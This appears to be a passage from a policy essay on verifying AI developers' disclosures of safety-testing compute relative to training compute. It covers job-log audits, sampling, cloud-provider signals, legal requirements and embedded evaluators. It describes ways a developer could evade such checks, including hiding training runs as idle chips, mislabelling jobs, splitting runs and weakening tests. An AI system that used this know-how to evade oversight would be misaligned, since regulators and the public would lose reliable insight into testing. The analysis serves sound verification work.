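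More efficient testing methods also lower the ratio, so a company might keep an old method to avoid having to explain a lower figure. It would have less reason to do this if it published the total cost of testing, including staff, and the results of any comparison between old and new methods.

Sharing safety tests also lowers the ratio, making companies look less diligent. Suppose two companies each use 100 billion tokens to search for the same kinds of attack on similar models. If they divide the search and exchange findings, each needs only 50 billion tokens, plus a small amount to check that the other's attacks work on its own model. Both ratios fall by almost half, though each company may know as much as before. Next to the ratio, companies could list shared tests and any that outsiders ran, with an estimate of the compute these replaced. But competitors would have to agree on how to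 divide the credit.

### What further disclosure would miss

Most of the tactics above leave some trace in a company's records, which a more detailed report would reveal. But the company chooses what to report, so a disclosure that relied on the company alone would not reveal hidden chips. Someone would have to compare the disclosure with outside evidence, such as a supplier's records.

Summary figures offer especially weak protection against a determined cheat. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying agreements between hostile countries, argues that totals such as a model's training compute, or the split between training and inference, "provide little information about compliance" with detailed rules. It calls for evidence about individual computing jobs and for ways to detect hidden ones. A company publishing an ordinary report is a less capable opponent than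 a hostile state, but a single ratio contains even less information than the totals the essay criticises.

Records of individual jobs would not show why testers chose their tests. A team that expects an alarming result from one kind of hacking exercise can choose another, give the model clumsy instructions, or stop developing a better method. The logs would still show thousands of real attempts at a safety test. Experts who read the transcripts and repeated the test with better instructions might find a capability the first test missed, but they could not tell whether the original team had been dishonest, short of time or less skilled.

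## How a disclosure could be checked and required

Outsiders can check few of the claims that AI developers publish. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, tried to validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released alongside them. Of these, 21% were directly verifiable. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from model documentation and evaluation reports. Good support was least common among safety claims, at 26.3%, compared with 38.1% for all claims. A ratio of safety-testing compute to training compute would be just as hard to check if it were published without supporting records.

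VCAD, the November 2026 proposal for verified disclosures, is the most detailed plan for auditing compute figures. It is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but some of its records and procedures could also help check a disclosed ratio of safety-testing compute to training compute.

### From job log to published report

Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database of all the compute it uses. Every job would fall into one of four types: research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, or monitoring. The database would record who ran each job, on which chips and when. For inference, it would also record the model, the tokens and usually the transcript. For research jobs, it would record the code and datasets, and which AI agent started the job, if one did.

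This design creates a problem for safety tests. Dean and Larsen define evaluations as internal inference, but their sample log lists a job that runs the script "evals.py" under research and development. Research entries have no field for the model or the transcript. An auditor who found a safety test there might not be able to tell which model was tested, and so which model's ratio should include the test.

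The company then converts its chip-hours to a common unit. The sample job took 12,400 hours on GB200 chips, or about 31,400 H100-hours at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Next, AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. An auditor would need to check this estimate carefully, because a company could hide a training run by reporting its chips as idle.

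The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, conversion rates and estimated error. The report also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. An outside auditor verifies the report, which lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. As Lifland explains, the auditor has to establish both that the compute it can see matches the company's claims and that the company is not using other compute hidden from the auditor.

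### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen estimate a 6% error, assuming additional auditing measures. They reached this figure by reasoning about possible attacks and defences, not by running a trial audit, and they give no unit in their summary of it.

A safety-testing figure depends heavily on the unit used to report it. The table uses the hypothetical company, in which capability research takes 64% of all compute, and assumes, as before, that safety testing takes 0.5%.

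| Possible meaning of "6%" | Error as a share of all compute | Compared with testing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percentage points of all compute | 6% | 12 times as large |
| 6% of capability research | 3.8% | almost 8 times as large |
| 6% of capability research, after a cut to 15% of all compute | 0.9% | almost twice as large |
| 6% of the testing figure itself | 0.03% | about a seventeenth as large |

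The most natural reading seems to be percentage points of all compute, because a cheating company would hide or mislabel some amount of its total. The example's 4% for non-capabilities research could then be anything from zero to 10%. Dean and Larsen estimate the effect of a 15% cap. A company that appeared to meet that cap could be using as much as 21%, which would be a serious breach but still far below the original 64%.

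The audit could confirm the testing figure only on the last reading in the table. VCAD gives no reason to expect that much precision, since it does not report testing separately. Some errors in the testing figure would not count as errors in an audit of capability research. If the company labelled 1 unit of monitoring as testing, its reported testing compute would triple from 0.5 units to 1.5, while capability research stayed at 64.

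### Auditing the two halves separately

An auditor could get a much better testing figure by sampling only from the company's list of testing jobs, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, and reading the code and transcripts. If all 60 jobs in a sample were real tests, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the company had mislabelled less than 5% of its testing compute. That would mean at least 0.475 of the reported 0.5 units were real testing, even if the auditor knew nothing about the other 99.5.

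Training compute needs a different kind of check. A developer that wants a high testing ratio has an incentive to overstate its testing and leave out some of its training, just as a company might mislead financial auditors by listing assets it does not own and omitting debts it owes. Sampling the listed jobs can expose false tests, but it cannot reveal a training run that is missing from the list. If the company in the example had hidden 6 units of training in addition to the 6.4 it declared, its true ratio would be 4% instead of 7.8%.

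### What auditors can see

Counting a company's chips puts an upper limit on the compute it could have used. The United Nations brief suggests measuring computing resources by operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. A company with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If it logs 31 million as used and reports 2 million as idle, 600,000 are unaccounted for. That is less than 2% of the total, but more than three times what the company would use for testing at 0.5%.

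A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. It can also measure power use and network traffic without reading the customer's code. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Inference for customers tends to run on smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. A developer might try to disguise a training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) studies this tactic under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe and proposes a way to detect it.

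Reinforcement learning makes the pattern harder to read, since it mixes inference with training. An auditor with access to the model and code could also rerun some of the recorded inputs and compare the outputs. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes claims that companies might one day be able to prove, such as that certain chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular model that has passed certain evaluations, or that training is following agreed code and data.

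All of these claims concern what the chips are calculating, but whether a job is a safety test depends on why the company ran it. Suppose a company gives a model the same hacking exercise twice, once to decide whether to release the model and once to produce training data for its successor. The chips do the same work both times, the cloud provider sees the same traffic, and even the code may be identical.

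To tell safety testing apart from training, an auditor would need the job logs and probably interviews with staff. The logs should show which team started each job and whether its output went into training. The company could also register each test in advance, naming the model and the decision that the result would inform. Registration would make it harder for the company to relabel old jobs to reach the ratio it wanted to report, but it would not settle how to count a test that also helped the product team.

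### What the rules require now

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two such thresholds, one in the EU AI Act and one in a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. No comparable legal measure exists for testing compute.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this disclosure. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give their evaluation teams adequate compute budgets, with enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. They also have to describe, but not necessarily quantify, the resources they gave to internal and outside evaluators in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models.

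"Adequate" leaves a lot of room for judgement. A company that stopped AISI's hacking tests at 10 million tokens could have considered its budget adequate without knowing what its model would have solved with 50 million. The AI Office would have a firmer basis for judging if it asked how much compute each test used.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states require published safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. Neither law sets a standard for how much compute is adequate for testing or requires developers to disclose how much they use.

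The Frontier Act now has a rival in Congress, a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He is not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Neither bill has become law, so neither yet requires developers to disclose testing resources.

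Anthropic's policy proposal would require developers to test their models, summarise the results and have at least one qualified outside evaluator publish a review. It also states that evaluators need funding and enough access to models, but the proposal's summary does not specify how much compute they should have. Amodei has since included testing and auditing among five principles for legislation.

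Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including their compute disclosures in the framework that SB 53 requires. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That may be too little, since lying in the earlier example became unprofitable only when the penalty reached about $100 million.

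For this reason, they want companies to start making the disclosures as soon as possible in a place that carries real liability, such as their financial reports, where investors could sue over a false figure. The disclosures would also depend less on state law, which a federal bill like Anthropic's could override.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has started bringing in outsiders who could do some of this checking. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions but cannot veto the publication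 of METR's conclusions.

Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

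Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. A claim about the amount of testing would suit this approach if it were precise, for example that a company used at least 100 billion tokens to test a named model before release. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

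Evaluators may also lack independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent, partly because of its social connections. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties might require an accountant to withdraw.

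Gyges also objects to METR's funding. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and tokens. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic could withdraw the free tokens, though receiving them does not prove that METR depends on the company.

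Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*. METR still publicly criticised the company's evidence, which suggests that it does not always protect Anthropic.

Social ties may matter less for an audit of testing compute than for a judgement about catastrophic risk. A second auditor could recount the chip-hours from the same records, and any large difference would need an explanation. An auditor would have more room for favouritism when deciding whether doubtful jobs were safety tests.

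Gyges's other objections are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. A small team could check 60 sampled tests, but it would struggle to search a whole company for hidden training. An accounting firm could reconcile the chip records while specialists in AI evaluation judged the tests. A law could give both of them access that the company could not withdraw.

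### Publication and confidentiality

Anthropic says it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

A company that published its number of test tokens could make the amount of its training data harder to estimate by giving the ratio of testing compute to training compute only as a range. If it used 100 billion test tokens and reported a ratio between 0.1% and 0.2%, competitors could work out only that it had trained on roughly 17 trillion to 33 trillion tokens. Readers could still see that the ratio was not suspiciously low.

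Publishing the compute spent on each kind of test could create a security risk. If a company had tested heavily for hacking but hardly at all for biological weapons, the figures might show an attacker where to look for weaknesses. A regulator could receive the full breakdown in confidence while the public saw only the total. The EU's reports to the AI Office already offer a channel for this. Anthropic proposes a similar arrangement for security, in which companies describe their protections publicly in broad terms and give a government agency the details on request.

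Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. Under confidential reporting, a regulator could still question a company about a suspiciously small test programme. But customers could not use the figure to choose between products, and outside researchers could not look for mistakes the regulator had missed. Companies would also feel less pressure to match a more careful rival. Dean and Larsen hope verified disclosures will start a "race to the top", which requires competitors and the public to know what each company is doing.

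An auditor can make a confidential check more useful by explaining what it saw. METR's October assessment of Anthropic included a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A compute auditor could similarly state which records it examined and how many tests it sampled.

Technology might eventually reduce the need to trust the auditor with secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network traffic of a company's servers, and an audit environment that releases only a disclosure in an agreed format. Repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring would guard against tampering by either side. The system might release the ratio of safety-testing compute to training compute as a single percentage with a margin of error. The company and the auditor would still have to agree beforehand how the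 system should identify a safety test.
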